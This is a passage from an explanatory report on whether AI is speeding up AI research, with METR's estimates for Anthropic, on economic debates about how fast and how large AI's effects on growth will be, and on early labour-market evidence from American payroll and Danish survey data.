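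The raw results moved in AI's favour. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4 percent less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals ran from a sizeable saving to a 9 percent slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

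The old finding that AI slows developers down is out of date, but no comparable trial has replaced it, so claims of a 10- or 12-fold gain are hard to check. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Computing may explain more of the acceleration than METR concluded. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but researchers also use computing to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would buy more computing for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress in methods is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is experimental computing. For progress to become 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, researchers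 would have to become 5.3 times as productive. If experimental computing grew in step with their output, they would have to become only 2.5 times as productive.

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, but infers this from what Anthropic had reason to do rather than from published records of what it did. The share also depends partly on how credit is assigned, because if AI produces so many good ideas that the company buys chips to test them, AI is still one cause of the extra progress. Separating AI's contribution from that of the extra chips still matters for what happens next, since a company can't keep multiplying its chips as easily as it can run more copies of a model.

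Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's trend shows no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

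This would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI now explains most of the faster pace. If the cause was a one-off improvement in training, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at their new, steady rate. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the rate itself should keep rising, and other companies with similar models should speed up too. One year of scores is too little to tell which explanation is right.

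### How the failures and the acceleration fit together

Epoch tested whether AI could finish work alone to a professional standard, as did Kirgis and colleagues. METR estimated how quickly a company improves its models when people and AI work together. AI can fail to finish professional work alone and still transform how people and AI improve models together.

Suppose a research project takes 50 hours: 45 for writing code and running experiments, and five for choosing the question and judging the result. If AI reduces the 45 hours to one, the project takes six hours, and the researcher can complete more than eight times as many projects in the same time. But if the AI worked alone and chose badly, every project would fail. The agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues fit this pattern. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected their work.

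METR's findings inside Anthropic are consistent with this. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. In this example, the human part takes five of the remaining six hours, so faster coding can't help much more. Further large gains would require AI to improve at judgement, where it was weakest in Epoch's trials. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also redacted the details of that analysis.

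Outsiders also test different models from those AI companies use internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the steeper trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. An outside trial can therefore be accurate about the models customers can buy but several months behind those the company's own researchers are using.

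If a company made four years' progress in one, the choice of benchmarks would hardly matter, but at about twice the old rate, even a numerical threshold has not produced agreement. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate of capability improvement before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the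 threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had.

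## Economic arguments about the size and speed of the effects

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate concerns benchmark scores at one company. A hospital or an insurer gains nothing from higher scores until it uses the models, and may gain little until it changes how it works. One well-known estimate puts AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1 percent over ten years, while other economists have built economic models in which growth keeps accelerating. The results differ mainly because the economists start from different assumptions, some of which can be checked.

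### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, made the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades". They argue that a new technology must first pass through several stages, each slowed by something different. Narayanan set out the stages in slides with the same title for a World Bank conference.

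| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much the product helps | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
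| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms and changing laws and habits |

The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. In law, for example, a new language model is an invention and a research tool built on it is a product, but diffusion requires law firms to adopt the tool widely, as a review in the online journal Jotwell explains.

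Developing a useful product takes more than a capable model. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Developers also have to gather experience slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to train them on real roads and could extend the trials only as far as was safe.

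Users have reasons to be cautious too. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Their historical analogy is the electrification of factories. Inventors had built the electric dynamo by the 1870s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half, according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, in which Buteau summarises research by the economic historian Paul David. Steam had also been slow, taking nearly 50 years to show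 up in productivity figures, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*

Factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around electric power, DeLong writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. A steam-powered factory had one engine that drove every machine through long shafts and belts, so the shafts determined the layout. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building to suit the work. A firm that gives all its staff a chatbot but changes nothing else is like the owners who only replaced the engine.

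### What Narayanan and Kapoor added later

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if models keep improving quickly. Some readers had taken the phrase "AI as normal technology" to mean that AI would soon stop improving. By their reasoning, neither a disappointing new model nor the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for or against their view. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

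Competition may also cancel out some of the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the lawyers become more productive but the case ends no sooner. Some obstacles are unrelated to the quality of the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment from the mid-twentieth century, although the harm from delaying its replacement is obvious.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were paying more attention to removing such obstacles. With Rishi Bommasani, they wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change would still determine how quickly AI had its effects, but that analysts who find a bottleneck should go on to ask how it could be eased. For example, if AI suggests new drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, the next question is whether simulation or different regulation could shorten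 the testing.

The 2025 essay's forecast is harder to judge because the essay also recommended keeping AI under human control. If the effects turn out to be slow, the theory may have been right, or governments may have followed the advice.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may spend months choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors type treatment plans into a chatbot and ask what they have missed. The doctors don't need a committee's approval, because they can consult AI much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

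The two sides disagree about how commonly doctors use chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Neither figure measures whether hospitals have reorganised around AI.

*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, suggests that AI might adapt to the job. With earlier technologies, firms had to restructure jobs around the machine. A capable agent might instead read a firm's old emails, work out its unwritten procedures and connect its incompatible databases. That would remove much of the cost of adaptation, but a law requiring a doctor's signature would still apply.

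Fast firms could also take customers from slow ones. An insurer that runs mostly on AI from its first day has no old departments to reorganise. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, as an example of how such newcomers might behave. Even so, a newcomer with 0.1 percent of a market would need about nine years to reach half of it if its share doubled every year. That is much faster than electrification, although new banks and hospitals would also need licences.

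Software also spreads faster than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it removes only one of several delays. The owners who swapped engines and gained little are evidence for this. Still, some of the delay in electrification came from the need for new buildings. An office can change its procedures without a new building, so "decades" may be too long an estimate for office work even if the rest of the theory is right.

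The comparison with electricity might be wrong altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) points out that earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on one historical case, but it doesn't provide another estimate of how quickly the effects will arrive. The paper also describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

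### Acemoglu's estimate

A theory of diffusion can say when the gains will come without saying how large they will be. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the size in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper:

productivity gain = affected tasks' share of total costs × average saving on those tasks

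If AI takes a quarter off the cost of tasks that make up a tenth of all costs, the gain is 2.5 percent. Acemoglu used three main inputs:

- About 20 percent of work, by value, was exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do it or greatly speed it up.
- Within ten years, businesses could profitably use AI for about 23 percent of the exposed work, which comes to 4.6 percent of all work.
- On those tasks, AI would save about 27 percent of labour costs. Because labour is only a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

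Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.5 percent because the available experiments had mostly measured savings on easy tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes the same concern, that AI will be harder to use for complex work that depends on context.

Two of the three inputs now look too low. The exposure figure came from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before they could work through a long task on someone's computer. At the rate METR has measured, the time horizon of the best models grew roughly thirtyfold between spring 2024 and February 2026. The 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, in which businesses had to pay to adapt a system to each job. A general agent needs less adapting, so more uses should be profitable.

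It is less clear whether the average saving has risen, because METR's second trial with software developers gave no reliable figure. If 40 percent of work is exposed, half of that is profitable to hand over to AI, and the average saving is 25 percent of total cost, the gain is 5 percent over ten years, more than seven times Acemoglu's figure. These inputs are guesses, but they show that his method can produce a substantial gain without an explosive one.

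The formula covers only the savings on existing work and leaves out new products and faster research, which may matter more. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them from those whose effect lasts. The light bulb made work after dark easier, but the gain was complete once every workshop had one. The microscope kept leading to new discoveries. If AI is more like the microscope, Acemoglu's estimate will have missed most of its effect.

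### Bottleneck tasks

The formula also works best for small changes. When AI makes most tasks very cheap, output becomes limited by the tasks that AI does not speed up. Narayanan expects such bottlenecks to remain even if AI can do any task that somebody can specify, because people will still do the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet release products only moderately faster and still need engineers.

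How much bottlenecks matter depends on how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses for machines and workers. When the elasticity is 1, each input's share of income stays the same however cheap the input becomes. When it is below 1, the scarce input's share grows.

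Suppose that the elasticity is one half. Let x be the amount done of each task, starting at 1 for every task. Output Y is then the harmonic mean of those amounts:

Y = 1 ÷ (the average of 1/x across all tasks)

At the start, output is 1. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks free, so x becomes enormous for those tasks and 1/x falls almost to zero. If every worker stays on the same tasks, x is still 1 for the remaining tenth. The average of 1/x is then 0.1, so output can rise at most tenfold. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, so x rises to 10. The average of 1/x then falls to 0.01, and output can rise a hundredfold.

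| Share of tasks that become free | Limit if workers stay put | Limit if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

More generally, if α is the automated share and σ is the elasticity, the limits are:

- workers stay put: (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ))
- all workers move: (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the formula for workers who move, which gives the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing. The calculation assumes that σ is below 1, all tasks start out equally important, workers are equally good at all of them, and nothing else runs short, such as energy or machines.

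The results depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows for an economy with advanced AI. If 90 percent of tasks are automated and all workers move to the rest, the limit is about 18-fold at an elasticity of 0.2 and 100,000-fold at 0.8. Even if there will always be bottlenecks, AI could make little difference, or it could make the world vastly richer before they stop it.

In the same example, with an elasticity of one half and 90 percent of tasks automated, anyone who does the remaining work can earn up to 100 times the original wage, whether or not other workers move into it. If all the others move, everyone earns that much, but if none do, a tenth of the workers receive all the income and the rest earn nothing. The same technology could therefore bring mass unemployment or very high pay, depending on whether people can do the work that is left.

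### The argument for explosive growth

Bottlenecks would stop mattering if AI could do every task. At present, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI could do all the work, the firm could buy more chips and robots and run more copies of the AI, so doubling its capital would double its output. It could then reinvest part of that output in more capital.

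That sustains growth but doesn't accelerate it. If capital keeps growing by 5 percent a year, it keeps doubling about every 14 years. For growth to accelerate, each unit of capital also has to become more productive as the economy expands.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way growth might become explosive. As data and capital accumulate, firms automate more tasks, until capital does nearly all the work. If productivity A then rises with output Y according to A = Y^ω, with ω greater than zero, growth is explosive. For example, suppose output is A × K, where K is capital, and ω is one half. Output then equals K². If output and capital both start at 1 and 5 percent of output goes into new capital each year, capital doubles in ten years, then again in five, then in two and a half. The equation gives an infinite amount of capital at year 20.

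No real economy can produce an infinite amount, because it would run out of land, energy and materials. The model still implies that growth would accelerate until something physical stopped it. But this result depends on assuming that no task is much harder to automate than the others.

Research might start to speed itself up much sooner than the whole economy does, because it needs fewer kinds of work. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The AI Futures Project expects this acceleration to start at AI companies, since they face little regulation and already know how to use their own models. It thinks the resulting systems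 could then help overcome other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sustained acceleration requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. It has to become capable enough to take over the research tasks that people still do, because those tasks otherwise impose a ceiling like the ones in the table. It has to become more efficient so that the same chips can run more AI researchers, because new ideas get harder to find and a fixed number of researchers, however capable, cannot keep up exponential progress.

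Even with both, progress accelerates only if discoveries don't get harder too quickly. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and after a year it finds a way to halve the computing power each AI researcher needs, so twice as many can run. If the next halving takes 1.5 times as much work, they find it in nine months, and the one after that in less than seven. If this pattern continues, any number of halvings would fit into four years. If each halving instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Research still benefits from its own results, but progress slows down. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that self-improvement is real but does not expect it to cause a fast takeoff.

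Experiments are another possible bottleneck. In Cotra's simple model, twice as many researchers make discoveries only 1.4 times as fast. A second halving that takes 1.5 times as much work would then take almost 13 months instead of nine, and the explosion would not happen. If better methods also halved the computing needed for experiments, the second halving would again take nine months. Nobody outside the AI companies has good enough data to say which case is closer to the truth.

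### How quickly the remaining tasks disappear

Many economists think bottlenecks would hold back growth even if AI did research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes 2017 work by Aghion and colleagues, who found that AI could in principle cause runaway growth but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit it. Jones and Tonetti reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a model in which AI can automate both production and research. But in another 2026 model, runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

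The bottleneck formula helps explain how both results are possible. With an elasticity of one half and workers who move freely, the limit on output quadruples whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. If each halving takes 50 years, the limit rises by 2.8 percent a year, which is close to ordinary growth. If it takes ten years, the limit rises by 15 percent a year, and if it takes two, the limit doubles every year. The speed at which the remaining share shrinks therefore matters more than its size at any moment.

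Physical work may be the slowest to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than tasks people find intellectually difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is limited, people would keep doing these tasks as long as automating them was very expensive. If computing power grows without limit, people would keep doing them only if at least one essential physical task was infinitely expensive to automate. It is hard to think of such a task, so physical work seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it permanently.

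Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside its technical design. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

### Observations that could settle the dispute

Neither a record benchmark score nor a failure to book a flight would show which of the two views is right. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would probably master most existing benchmarks within a few years, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

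They did agree that the normal-technology view would be wrong if, within the next decade, developers built and deployed AI that could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Each of the narrower assumptions behind the dispute has a test that could give an answer sooner.

| Question | If the effects are slow | If the effects are fast | What to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
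| Who has to adapt? | Existing firms reorganise over decades | AI adapts to the firm, or new firms replace old ones | The market share of firms built around AI in lightly regulated trades, such as translation |
| How does AI learn a job? | Through years of real use | Mostly in the laboratory | How much correction a new model needs in its first month at an unfamiliar job |
| How much human work remains? | Enough to set the pace | A rapidly shrinking share | Whether human hours per finished project keep falling after AI does 90 percent of the tasks |
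| Does research keep accelerating? | Discoveries get harder faster than AI can add researchers | AI adds researchers faster than discoveries get harder | The time between successive halvings of the computing needed to reach a given level of ability |

The research test could give the earliest answer, because AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their tools. It would have to account for any increase in the chips used for experiments, because more chips could shorten the intervals without better researchers. But the companies hold the figures, and Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's published assessment.

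## What has happened to jobs and productivity

The economists' models cover decades, but the four years of employment figures since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 can at least be used to test shorter-term warnings. The best known came in 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). In June 2026 Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, warned of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). She had just co-founded RAISE US, a worker-retraining non-profit whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

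One part of Amodei's prediction, the halving of entry-level office work, could easily happen without the other, unemployment of 10 percent. Of every 100 people in the American labour force, about 96 have jobs and four are looking for one. Unemployment of 10 percent would mean that six of the 96 had lost their jobs. For the halving of entry-level office work to account for all six, that work would have to make up 12 of the 96 jobs, or an eighth of all employment. The share is probably much smaller, so AI could wreck the job market for new graduates without bringing unemployment anywhere near 10 percent, unless experienced workers lost their jobs too.

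### How exposure studies work

Economists can't observe what employment would have been without AI, so they compare occupations in which many tasks are exposed to AI, such as bookkeeping, with occupations in which few are, such as roofing. They rate each occupation's exposure, track employment in both groups from before ChatGPT to the present, and measure any gap that opens between them. If the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the gap is the effect of AI.

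Most of the arguments are about that "if". Exposed jobs are largely office jobs, and a lot has happened to offices since 2020:

- The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, which made it more expensive for firms to expand.
- Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.
- Firms that had learned to manage people remotely could more easily send work abroad, and may have become less willing to train beginners they rarely met.
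- Students whose education suffered during the pandemic may have graduated with weaker skills.

Any of these could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations even if nobody had invented language models.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The latest version runs to June 2026 and finds no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

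Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the more exposed occupations (the top two of five groups) and grown by about 10 percent in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. There is no comparable shortfall among experienced workers.

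Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young people already in highly exposed jobs left or lost them less often after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much as it did among young people in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. The losses were largest in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records, people mostly have Claude do a task for them. Young workers' employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. One would expect this difference if AI were the cause, and it is hard to see why interest rates would produce it.

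Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some respect other than exposure to AI. These figures show how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in percentage points |
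|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Remote work explains a little of it. Outsourcing probably doesn't explain all of it, because a gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

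Education is a much more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. But it isn't clear whether adjusting for education is right. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the share of graduates in an occupation is partly a measure of exposure, and adjusting for it removes some of AI's effect. But if the pandemic harmed graduates' skills, the smaller, adjusted gap is closer to the truth. An exposure gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so damage to university education can't explain the whole gap.

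Employers did over-hire during the pandemic. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and were complete by late 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, but relative employment kept falling for more than three years, including after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

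The gap may be this large only among ADP's customers, which are larger than typical firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but only about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. The Census Bureau changed how it weights that survey in 2024, which may explain some of the difference. Young people might also have found work at small new firms that ADP's sample leaves out.

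Entry-level hiring seems to have declined in office work exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause of a good part of the decline. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

### What happened at Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposure ratings measure what AI could do in a job, not whether workers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about use in a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountancy, journalism, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to government records of each worker's pay and hours, and compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, both before and after ChatGPT's release.

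Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, even for people who used them every day or reported saving a lot of time. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction.

Work changed in other ways. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI's output or writing policies for its use. Among all users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Users were also more likely to change occupations. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to raise average earnings.

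Employment of people early in their careers also fell in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI were replacing these workers, employment should have fallen most at the workplaces that encouraged its use. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the American study.

AI could still have reduced employment without Humlum and Vestergaard detecting it. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used one on the job, so they were comparing heavy use with lighter use. Competition could also hide job losses. Suppose one accountancy firm adopts AI and takes clients from another that doesn't. The adopter keeps its trainees because it has more work, while its rival stops hiring, so employment looks healthier at the firm that adopted AI even though AI caused the job losses. Employers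 might also freeze hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them happened in Denmark on a large enough scale to hide an effect on jobs.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in timing and in who was counted. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. The American records run 18 months longer, into a period when agents could carry out long software tasks on their own. The Danish survey also went to people who already had jobs in exposed occupations, so its figures on individual pay exclude graduates whom nobody hired. The workplace figures do include new hires, but only up to the end of 2024.

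Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution studied whether AI has changed the American labour market as a whole. They found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not risen either. An update with data to March 2026 still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, Particle.news reports in *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. The mix of occupations was changing at about the pace it did when computers and the internet spread, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

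Yale's results are compatible with a sharp loss of jobs for beginners, because such a loss is easy to miss in national figures. Suppose exposed entry-level jobs are 2 percent of employment and a fifth of them disappear. Total employment falls by 0.4 percent, or 640,000 jobs in an economy with 160 million, which a few months of ordinary growth could offset. If high-exposure occupations of all kinds previously made up 30 percent of jobs, their share falls to 29.7 percent, a change that would barely show on a chart.

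The loss might not show up in the unemployment rate either. If all 640,000 people looked for other work, the rate would rise from 4.0 to about 4.4 percent. If they went back to university or gave up looking, it would hardly change, because only people looking for work count as unemployed.

Something similar happened among the youngest workers in ADP's records. In 2022, 57 percent of these 22- to 25-year-olds worked in exposed jobs. The group then lost 11 percent of those jobs, which alone would have cut its employment by about 6 percent, but growth in other occupations limited the total fall to about 2 percent. That total doesn't reflect the loss to someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a warehouse.

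Even researchers who study young Americans still disagree on some points. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records and still found an effect of AI. They suspect that the different data explain the different results. Payrolls are probably the better guide to who has a job, since people may be slow to update their profiles and employers sometimes advertise posts they don't seriously intend to fill.

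### The American job market in late 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, but only because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force shrank by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist quoted in the article still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one and firms were running out of people to hire.

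Little in that month's figures points to AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, but AI can do relatively little of the work in either. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so real pay fell slightly. A fall lasting several years would be part of the test for the feared disruption of jobs. But up to June, base pay had moved similarly in occupations exposed to AI and those not exposed, so AI is an unlikely cause so far.

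White-collar work has been declining for longer. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US estimate that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to people not being hired in the first place, which fits the payroll records. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while in the wider economy it barely changed.

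The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs assumes that an old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment had been going to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, no jobs would be missing. RAISE US exists to help workers displaced by AI, so it has some incentive to find them, although the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The actual fall in white-collar employment is harder to dismiss. It has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But AI is unlikely to have started the fall, which began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised around it.

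### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which the payroll records suggest account for most of the change. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is about 130,000 a year, less than 0.1% of US employment.

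The count may also be too high, since "AI" is a more flattering explanation for a layoff than falling sales. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, gives some reason to suspect this. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, a fall of 97 percent. AI did not become less capable in those months, but a few big announcements can dominate a single month, and fashions in what executives tell investors probably matter too. Andy Challenger suggests that some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work.

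Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. It would be a mistake to subtract this from the 208,000 layoffs, though newspapers often compare the two, because the layoff figure counts announcements and the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend. The construction jobs will also end when the data centres are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can retrain as electricians before then.

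People who lose their jobs can suffer for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest, with job searches running about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the payroll study, because experienced workers can be less likely than beginners to miss out on jobs because of AI and still have more to lose if they are laid off.

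### How many firms use AI, and whether it has made them more productive

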